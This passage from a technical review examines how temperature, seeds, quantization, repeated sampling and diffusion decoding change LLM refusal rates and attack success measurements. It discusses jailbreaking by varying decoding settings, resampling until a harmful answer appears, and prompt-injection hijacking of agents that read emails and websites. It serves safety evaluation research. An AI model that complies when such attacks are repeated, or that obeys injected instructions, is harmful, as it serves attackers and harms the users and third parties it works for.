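Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$ (refusal, partial help or full compliance), and $N$ is 20. One request for copyrighted text was refused 2 times, partially helped 11 times and fully complied with 7 times, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

| Model | Flip rate over all 20 runs | Unstable prompts | Refusal rate |
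|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

A high refusal rate is no guarantee of stability: Qwen 3 8B refused the most and also had the highest flip rate.

These flip rates mix the effects of temperature and seed. When only the seed changed, the average flip rate across the four models was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Individual labels were therefore much less stable at the higher temperature.

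Flip rates also depend on how the evaluator counts. One odd response in 20 is enough for a flip, so the rate rises with more runs, and it falls with fewer labels. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Much of the instability is therefore between refusal and partial help. Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used the same labels and the same number of runs.

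The least stable prompts, with an index below 0.5, were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics or passages from books. This makes the overall figures less alarming than they look, since inconsistent refusals matter less for song lyrics than for weapons. But one request for harmful instructions also got inconsistent responses, with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. Prompts with blunt words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to be more stable and prompts of several sentences less stable, though both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21).

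### Flips at temperature 0 and grader noise

Part of the 7.8% flip rate at temperature 0 comes from differences in the response text between runs, probably because of rounding. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical responses in all five temperature-0 runs for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

The grader accounts for some of the rest. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still returned mixed labels for nine of those prompts. The grader therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, or 11%. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 flips by itself, though this is a rough estimate because the prompts with identical responses are not a random sample. For Llama 3.1, the same check found mixed labels on only 1 of 643 prompts.

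Larsen ran the Claude grader at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made this worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, and that of GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. A temperature of 0 is the better choice for a grader, but it leaves some noise.

Larsen also used Llama 3.1 70B as a second grader for responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Keeping only the responses the two graders agreed on lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing this difference to grader noise, because the filter also removes responses that really are borderline.

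Rerunning an evaluation at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) can change whether a model refuses a given prompt, but it usually has little effect on the average refusal rate. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical when the same evaluation ran again, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

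### How many samples does each prompt need?

Larsen estimated how often a few samples give the same majority label as the full set, using Llama 3.1 8B. The first version of the paper pooled all four temperatures and recommended at least three samples per prompt, which matched the full set about 95% of the time. The revised version keeps three as a general minimum but adds separate figures for each temperature:

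| Temperature | Agreement with one sample per prompt | Agreement with three samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

For more than 97% agreement, the revised version recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and all five at 0.7 and 1.0. The three samples recommended in the first version are therefore little better than one under greedy decoding, and too few at temperature 1.0.

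The data only partly support the advice for high temperatures. They can show that three samples are too few at temperature 1.0, but not that five are enough, because the reference label is the majority of the same five samples. Five samples therefore match it 100% of the time by definition.

The number of samples needed per prompt also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Larsen's figures are for labeling each prompt correctly. Estimating the average refusal rate takes far fewer samples. If 175 of the 876 prompts each had a 50% chance of being refused and the rest never changed, the refusal rate measured with one sample per prompt would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points. Finding out whether a prompt can ever produce an unsafe answer takes many more samples than either task.

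That calculation assumes that random variation on one prompt is independent of variation on the next, which may not be true. Howard and colleagues took prompts that models refused under greedy decoding, ran them at temperature 2 with ten seeds, and measured how many were still refused with each seed. For Gemma 4 E4B, which had 967 such prompts, the standard deviation across seeds was 5.1 percentage points. If the draws had been independent, it would have been at most about 1.1 points. One possible cause is that the software started every prompt in a run from the same seed, so a single unlucky random number affected many prompts at once. If so, evaluators could avoid the problem by giving each prompt its own seed. Until they do, a single run at high temperature may be much less precise than its number of prompts suggests.

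### Average scores and quantization

Temperature changes average scores less than it changes individual labels, and its effect differs between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 on SORRY-Bench, using a small Llama model, a Mistral model and fine-tuned versions of both. The average harmfulness of the Llama-based models was always higher at 0.7, while temperature made no visible difference for the Mistral-based models. Even for Llama, the ranges of harmfulness scores across training runs overlapped so much between the two temperatures that a researcher who trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

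Howard and colleagues tested seven open models at higher temperatures. The table gives their results for 2,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. The first two columns show the share of requests refused under greedy decoding that still received a coherent refusal under sampling. The last two show the refusal rate on harmful requests.

| Model | Surviving refusals, temperature 1 | Surviving refusals, temperature 2 | Harmful requests refused, greedy | Harmful requests refused, temperature 2 |
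|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 96.7% | 93.2% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 94.0% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.3% | 94.9% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% | 90.7% | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.5% | 92.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 93.0% | 86.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5% | 84.0% | 88.3% | 78.7% |

At temperature 2, five of the seven models no longer refused 5% to 9% of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding, but their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by only 1 to 3 points. The rates fell so little partly because some of the requests the models stopped refusing were harmless, and probably also because the models refused some harmful requests they had answered under greedy decoding. The other two models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 6.4 and 9.6 points.

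People who run a model on their own hardware often change its precision as well as its temperature. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but adds rounding error. This error could weaken the model's tendency to refuse, and a high temperature could then make it more likely to comply. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested this with nine models from six families, at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six safety models graded about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations.

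Temperature mostly affected how consistent the labels were. For the most vulnerable models, consistency fell sharply as the temperature rose, and the flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate (ASR) changed only modestly. Reducing precision from 16 to 4 bits left the ASR the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

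The combined effect of the two settings was usually smaller than their separate effects added together. Prasad and Pal's index of compounding, which is negative in such cases, was mostly negative and ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. An evaluator could reasonably test each setting separately first, and save the full grid for models that do badly on either.

Quantization also shows why a changed label is weak evidence that a setting had an effect. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 8-bit copies of three small models with the originals, using greedy decoding and software that gave identical output when rerun. Kaya forced the first eight tokens of each reply to be compliant, which left many replies close to the line between continuing and refusing. The 8-bit copies changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the share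 of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points, well within chance. A claim that a setting has an effect therefore needs evidence of a shift in the overall rate, preferably compared with the shift from a change that should not matter.

4-bit quantization raised some rates and lowered others. A 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, while a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued a forced harmful reply more often than its original did. Prasad and Pal found that quantization is harmless for most models, but a particular copy still needs its own test.

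Social-bias tests show the same pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch when the model was uncertain. This is what we would expect from the two-token example, since a small disturbance can only reverse a close choice.

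### When lower compliance is not safer behaviour

Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B fully complied least often at the highest temperature, 1.0, where the rate was 3.0%, compared with 5.9% over all temperatures. Larsen thinks it more likely that the text had become less coherent and no longer engaged with the request than that a high temperature is safer. That would fit the OLMo results, where one grader found no fulfilled requests at temperature 1.6. But Larsen did not measure coherence. A higher temperature also lowers compliance on prompts where the model leans towards complying, which could also explain the low rate, and some full answers may have become partial ones.

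Howard and colleagues checked each response for coherence with an automatic detector that looks for improbable word sequences, heavy repetition and strings that are not English words. With Llama 3.1 8B's default top-p of 0.9, the detector flagged 70.5% of responses at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.0. A compliance rate for that configuration at temperature 2.0 would be meaningless because almost none of the output was readable.

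They then switched Llama to p-less sampling, a stricter cutoff that keeps the text coherent at high temperatures. At temperature 2.0, the model still refused 92% of the WildJailbreak prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. The same model at the same temperature can produce either near-total nonsense or mostly ordinary refusals, depending on which tokens the software removes before sampling, so readers need to know the cutoff to interpret a reported temperature.

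Graders label incoherent text unreliably, so Howard and colleagues sorted responses into coherent refusals, coherent non-refusals, and incoherent or unclassifiable text. This simple fix prevents incoherent responses from counting as safe or dangerous.

Raising the temperature also changes how a model words its refusals. Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B's responses at several temperatures, using harmful prompts that it refuses under greedy decoding. The share of responses that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. A grader that searches for stock phrases would therefore greatly overstate the loss of safety.

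### Is temperature just a change of threshold?

One could think of temperature as changing how cautious a model is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study uncertain judgements, separates errors due to sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, from errors due to the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. If temperature changed only a model's criterion for refusing, a higher setting that made the model refuse fewer harmful requests would also make it refuse fewer harmless ones, and its ability to tell them apart would stay the same.

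*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the idea on factual questions, with three models, seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 and 168,000 trials. It measured evidence as the average log-probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. It measured sensitivity as how well this average separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Raising the temperature shifted the criterion as expected, but sensitivity also rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures, far beyond the equivalence margin of 0.016 that Cacioli had set in advance. The models didn't become more knowledgeable. For example, the untuned Llama 3 model's accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli attributes the rise in sensitivity to higher temperatures spreading out the probabilities of the answers, which makes right and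 wrong answers easier to separate. Temperature also changes which answer the model gives, whereas a person who adopts a new criterion still judges the same stimulus.

None of Cacioli's questions tested refusal, so the numbers do not carry over to safety benchmarks, but the general point probably does. In the two-token example, changing the threshold would move every prompt's probability in the same direction, while raising the temperature pulls the probabilities towards one half from both sides.

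A shift in the model's threshold for refusing also doesn't explain all the refusal data that Howard and colleagues collected. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, Gemma 4 E4B behaved roughly as if its threshold had moved. Between greedy decoding and temperature 2, the share of harmful requests it refused fell slightly, from 95.0% to 94.1%, and the share of harmless requests it answered rose from 71.0% to 76.6%. Qwen3.8-27B got worse at both tasks on WildJailbreak. It refused fewer harmful requests, as the table above shows, and it also answered fewer harmless ones, 84.7% instead of 91.9%. Part of this decline came from incoherent text, which made up as much as 7.2% of its responses and counted as a failure on both tasks. An evaluator who tests only harmful prompts can't tell these two patterns apart.

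### Do these results hold for larger and closed models?

Most of the evidence is from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Larsen warns that larger or closed models may behave differently. The few results on bigger models show no simple trend with size. In Howard and colleagues' table, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the smallest share of its greedy refusals at temperature 2. But its cutoffs were looser than those of the two smaller Qwen models, so size may not explain the difference. The three Gemma models shared the same cutoffs, and the middle-sized one was the least stable.

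*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found less variation in a larger model. It measured how much a harmfulness score varied across repeated responses to the same prompt. The average standard deviation was 0.21 and 0.23 for two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning, 0.105 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B. But training may matter more than size, because the models were trained differently and Qwen3-8B varied about half as much as the DeepSeek-based models, which are of similar size (7 to 8 billion parameters). Much of the variation came from the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Holding that reasoning fixed reduced the spread for the two DeepSeek-based models by about half.

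There is less evidence on closed models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had unstable labels but a steady average. The GPT models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were also less consistent at temperature 1.0 than at 0, but they were grading answers rather than deciding whether to refuse.

The pattern in Larsen's result therefore probably carries over, with individual labels becoming less stable as the temperature rises and the average moving much less, but the sizes of these effects probably don't. The 19% flip rate at temperature 1.0 comes from four small models with no cutoff on improbable tokens, and the rate for a large commercial model could be much higher or lower. Where the developer has removed control over the temperature, outside evaluators can't measure its effect, but they can still send each prompt several times and report how often the label changes.

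## Do some decoding settings make a model less safe, or does sampling more often do it?

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues argued that changing the decoding settings alone can break the safety training of open models. They varied only settings such as temperature, top-k and top-p, without changing the harmful requests. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a safety-trained open model from Meta, this gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, the automated search for adversarial strings.

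Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined these numbers and concluded that they estimate two different quantities. If so, they don't show that decoding settings are a bigger threat than one of the best-known attacks, even though they appear to.

### What the two numbers measure

For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of search on each prompt, used the final string to generate one response under one fixed configuration, and graded that response. For their own method, they drew eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 configurations, for a total of 392 responses per prompt. They then used a scoring model to pick the response that looked most harmful, and counted the prompt as broken if the grader judged that response harmful.

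Chouldechova and colleagues write the two estimands in symbols. Let $P$ be a prompt drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, $L(P;\phi)$ the model's response under configuration $\phi$, and $J$ the grader, which returns 1 for a harmful response. GCG's figure estimates

$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}} = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[J(L(\tau(P);\phi_0)) = 1\right]$$

where $\tau$ adds the adversarial string and $\phi_0$ is the fixed configuration. This is a one-shot rate. The other figure estimates

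$$\alpha_{\text{settings}} = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\max_{k=1,\dots,8} J(L(P;\phi)_k) = 1\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of 49 configurations and $k$ numbers the eight responses from each. The maximum equals 1 if any of the 392 responses is harmful, so this is an at-least-once rate. The formula simplifies slightly by leaving out the scoring model, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the grader directly changed the results only modestly.

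The extra responses greatly increase the chance of getting a harmful one. If each response to a prompt has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, all $K$ responses are safe with probability $(1-p)^K$, which gives the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^K$ for at least one harmful response. A prompt that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 ($p = 0.01$) therefore has a 1% chance of counting as broken with one response and a 98% chance with 392. To make the comparison fairer, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 chances, by testing 392 of the 500 strings that it produces during its search.

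### The replication on Llama 2

The mismatch made the comparison unfair, but the settings could still have an effect of their own. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 prompts. They drew 49 responses per prompt from each of the 49 configurations, and added two temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, that the original study had not tried. With this many responses, they could calculate both a one-shot rate and an at-least-once rate for each configuration.

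On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 across the configurations, except at the highest temperatures. The at-least-once rate over 49 responses rose with temperature and when top-k or top-p allowed more tokens. A second set of 160 prompts showed the same pattern.

As the temperature rose, the chance of a harmful response fell for many prompts but rose slightly from practically zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the average rate stayed flat. But even a small chance is often enough to produce a harmful response in 49 attempts, so the share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose.

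The two-token model from the previous section behaves in the same way. Applying the formula to each of its 100 prompts, 90 of which the model firmly refuses, and averaging gives:

| Temperature | One-shot rate | At-least-once rate, 49 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 35.2% |

Most of the jump at temperature 2 comes from the 90 firmly refused prompts. For each one, the model has a 0.7% chance of complying in a single response, but a 28% chance of complying at least once in 49 responses.

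Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high ASR comes from combining settings that make responses more varied with a rule that counts an attack as successful if any one of many responses succeeds. Neither is enough alone. Under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, for example, all 49 responses would be identical, so generating more than one would not raise the ASR.

### Two settings with the same one-shot rate

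A one-shot rate doesn't show how the risk is spread over prompts. Suppose a benchmark has a one-shot rate of 0.20 under each of two settings. Under setting A, a fifth of the prompts always get a harmful response and the rest never do. Under setting B, every prompt gets a harmful response a fifth of the time.

| | One response | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
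| Setting B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.0000001 |

Under A, sampling each prompt ten times finds no more failures than sampling once, because the same prompts fail every time. Under B, the chance that a prompt fails at least once in ten samples is $1-0.8^{10} = 0.89$, which matches the figure from Huang and colleagues only by coincidence.

The last column is the share of prompts for which every response is harmful. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes this as a measure of how consistently an attack works, and writes it as the average of $p^k$ over prompts, where $k$ is the number of attempts. Setting A is far worse by this measure, so which setting looks safer depends on the measure used.

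For a one-shot rate $m$, the at-least-once rate over $K$ independent responses must lie between $m$ and $1-(1-m)^K$, and A and B are the two extremes. The rate reaches the upper limit only if every prompt is equally risky. This is because the curve $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is a prompt's one-shot failure rate, flattens as $p$ grows, so extra risk adds less on a prompt that already fails often than on one that rarely fails. Evaluators therefore can't convert a published one-shot rate into an at-least-once rate without results for each prompt.

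### Does the re-analysis hold up?

The re-analysis does not rule out an effect of decoding settings on one-shot safety. The one-shot rate rose at the highest temperatures, and it climbed more clearly with temperature on Llama 2 7B than on the 13B model. Howard and colleagues found similar results on newer models, with two of the seven refusing noticeably fewer harmful requests at temperature 2. But some of the rise at high temperatures could come from graders mislabelling garbled text.

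*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) compared greedy decoding with 1,024 sampled responses to one harmful query, and found that average toxicity was higher under sampling for every model. A single query can't show whether sampling is less safe on average, because the direction of the difference depends on the greedy response. If that response is harmless, its toxicity is zero and sampling can only match or exceed it, whereas if it is harmful, sampling can only match or lower the rate of harmful responses. A test of average safety needs a full set of prompts, including some that the model answers under greedy decoding.

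Sampling more responses per request can raise the ASR a lot even when no setting changes. In the Llama 2 7B experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the ASR rose from 0% with one response per request to 50% with 100, with the temperature fixed at 0.8. Both results would be plausible if each of the 50 requests had a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer per response. About half of the requests would then produce at least one harmful answer in 100 responses, and a test with one response each would find none about 70% of the time. One of the researchers read the responses and informally judged the ASR with 100 responses to be about 42%, which suggests that grader errors do not explain most of the increase.

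Llama 2 dates from 2023, so results from it may not apply to current models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four later models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The method is adapted from reliability engineering, where engineers stress a component to expose its faults sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark based on the risks named in regulations and company policies, and ran each prompt up to 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

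For three of the models, the average failure rate barely changed with temperature. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. At least three of those five points must have come from less incoherent text, which Broadwater counted as a failure, rather than better refusals. At temperature 0, 6.1% of the model's responses were incoherent and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse clearly. These results agree with the flat one-shot rates on Llama 2 13B, though they only cover temperatures up to 0.8.

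Broadwater also argues that repeated sampling reveals failures that a quick test misses. At temperature 0, Gemma and GPT-OSS had similar safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 with three responses per prompt, but their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8% with 100 responses per prompt. The number of responses cannot explain this contrast, because a larger sample makes an average more precise but does not change its expected value. Part of the contrast comes from scoring, since a response that doesn't clearly refuse gets half credit in the safety score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. Even with half credit for those responses, though, Gemma would score only about 0.88 on the 100-response test, so something else, perhaps the grading, probably differed between the two tests.

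Sampling more responses per prompt raises the number of prompts with at least one failure, and Broadwater found this increase in all four models. That number reflects the at-least-once rate, whereas the average failure rate is a one-shot rate, the chance that a single response fails.

### Repeated attacks on newer systems

Repeated attempts also matter for AI agents, which read emails, files and websites while they work. An attacker can hide instructions in that material to make the agent do something harmful. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of such attacks by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate over five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

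About a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, almost none would have done so, which means the risk was very uneven across attacks. The agent's behaviour was somewhere between settings A and B.

A test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan shows a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. That calculation is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, because by then attacks have already succeeded on the easier cases and mostly the harder ones remain.

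### Which rate fits which threat?

The at-least-once rate is the relevant one for someone who can keep asking and can recognise a useful answer. The re-analysis shows that Huang and colleagues' comparison with GCG was unfair, but 0.89 may still be a reasonable estimate of the success rate such a person could achieve with 392 responses. Which rate to use depends on who might cause harm and how.

| Situation | Rate to use |
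|---|---|
| Many people each ask once | One-shot rate |
| Someone asks again until an answer works | At-least-once rate for the number of attempts they can make |
| Someone can also change the settings | At-least-once rate across several configurations |
| Harm occurs only if the model fails every time | Share of prompts for which all responses are harmful |
| A single failure anywhere would be a disaster | Chance of at least one failure over all expected requests |

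In the first situation, the expected number of harmful responses is the number of requests times the one-shot rate. Settings A and B would each produce about 20,000 harmful responses per 100,000 requests if users' requests resemble the benchmark's. Temperature matters little here if it leaves the one-shot rate unchanged.

For a persistent attacker, the number of possible attempts matters as much as the temperature. Many commercial services have removed control over temperature, but this doesn't stop users from repeating a request. A company that runs a model as a service can limit requests or suspend accounts. It can't do this when people run the model on their own hardware, where the main limits are computing cost and the time needed to check the answers.

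An attacker who can switch between decoding settings may break more prompts than the best single setting does. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, distinguish three measures for an attack with several variants: the best variant's ASR, the mean ASR over all variants, and the union coverage, which is the share of prompts that at least one variant breaks. The same measures apply to decoding settings. If two settings each break a different 20% of prompts, the best and mean ASR are both 20%, but the union coverage is 40%.

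Union coverage reported alone has the same weakness as the 0.89 figure. Two runs under one setting also break more prompts together than either does alone, simply because there are two. To find out whether changing the settings helps, an evaluator should compare responses spread over many settings with the same number of responses from the best single setting. On any one prompt, spreading the responses can't do better than using the setting that works best for that prompt. It can do better over a whole benchmark only if different prompts have different best settings.

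Claims about jailbreak methods need a similar control. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a large study that gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per prompt but tried each unmodified prompt only once. They drew 50 responses to each of the study's unmodified prompts from Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0 and got an at-least-once rate of 0.83. On the same model, the best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 and most of the others below 0.6.

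The 0.83 should be treated with some caution because the two studies used different graders and text at temperature 2.0 can be hard to grade. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that many of the prompts aren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using dating apps. Even so, part of these methods' apparent success probably comes from having many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified requests with the same number of responses and the same settings as the attack, and plotting success against the number of attempts.

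A full curve is useful because two attacks can change rank as the number of attempts grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one attack with GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt but a higher one by the 15th.

### Predicting the risk of many attempts from a few

Measuring the at-least-once rate for 1,000 attempts on every prompt is expensive. Feng and colleagues estimate it from fewer attempts by modelling how the risk varies between prompts. They assume that the values of $p$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the at-least-once rate is then approximately

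$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The share of prompts that have never failed shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have a very low risk, so the rate climbs slowly.

An evaluator who has already measured the rate $R_n$ for $n$ attempts can predict the rate for $N$ attempts from

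$$R_N \approx 1 - (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With 100 attempts per prompt, this method predicted the rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler baseline.

For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the share of attacks that had never succeeded fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.25. If the same rule held, the success rate after 1,000 attempts would be about 79%. That prediction is based on only two data points. It also relies on a Beta distribution, in which no prompt has a risk of exactly zero, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If a model would never answer some prompts, the prediction will eventually be too high.

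Developers also have to consider failures that are too rare to appear in a test but likely to happen somewhere among billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the chance that each query $i$ produces a given harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability $p_i$. If users send $n$ queries and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

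$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This extends the formula for repeated sampling to queries with different risks. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

The few most dangerous queries often account for much of this risk, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the riskiest queries they do have. They transform each elicitation probability $p_i$ to $-\log(-\log p_i)$ and fit a straight line to the ten highest values, relating the highest risks to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set.

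They tested this on queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In forecasts of the most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

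A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test. The method also assumes that real users' queries resemble the test queries. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling responses. That probability may differ from the chance that the model gives a useful harmful answer.

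Direct sampling is particularly uninformative when it finds no failures. If 100 responses to a prompt are all safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that measures of forecasting accuracy should be able to penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and should still work when a method estimates exactly zero.

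*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find rare failures with less sampling. The method pauses generation at intervals and shifts sampling toward the partial responses that look most likely to end in a failure. In their safety tests, it was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. It selects those partial responses using the model's internal representations, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed model.

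## What do step count, decoding order and sampler do in diffusion models?

A left-to-right model writes one token at a time, in order. A diffusion language model can fill in an answer in any order and several tokens at once, so the evaluator or the software has to choose the order and how many tokens to fill in at each step.

### How masked diffusion decoding works

The software first fixes the length of the answer, say 128 tokens, and places 128 mask symbols after the prompt. The network reads the prompt and the masks together and predicts probabilities over the vocabulary for each masked position. The sampler picks a candidate token for each of these positions, keeps some of the candidates, and turns the rest back into masks. The network and sampler repeat these steps on the partly filled text until no masks are left.

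Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, write this update as a rule with three cases. In slightly simplified notation, position $i$ after step $n$ is

$$x_i^n = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_i^n & \text{if the sampler keeps the candidate} \\ \text{mask} & \text{if it rejects the candidate} \\ x_i^{n-1} & \text{if the position was already filled} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{x}_i^n$ is the candidate. The third case means that a token, once kept, stays in the text. The remasking rule decides which candidates to keep. The usual rule keeps those with the highest probability, which researchers call confidence-based or greedy remasking. Random remasking ignores the probabilities and keeps candidates from randomly chosen positions.

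Many models also divide the answer into blocks. They finish one block before starting the next, but fill in the tokens within each block in any order. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli et al., 2026) describes this as a compromise between the two kinds of model.

| Setting | What it controls | In a left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | How many tokens the sampler fixes at once | One token at a time |
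| Remasking rule or order | Which positions it fills first | Always the next one |
| Block size | How far ahead it can write before finishing earlier text | No equivalent |
| Output length | How many masks it starts with | A limit that only cuts text off |

Increasing a diffusion model's output length can change even the first word of its answer, because the network also reads the empty positions. An ordinary token limit can cut an answer short, but it can't change the words before the cut.

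The step count matters because the sampler chooses the tokens within a step independently. Suppose a two-token reply should be "Sorry, no" 90% of the time and "Sure, here" 10% of the time. With two steps, the network conditions on the first token when it predicts the second, so the two always match. With one step, the sampler draws both tokens at once and produces "Sorry, no" 81% of the time, "Sure, here" 1% of the time, and a mixture such as "Sure, no" the remaining 18%. Both the refusal rate and the compliance rate have fallen, although the weights and the prompt are the same.

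### Errors that come from the sampler alone

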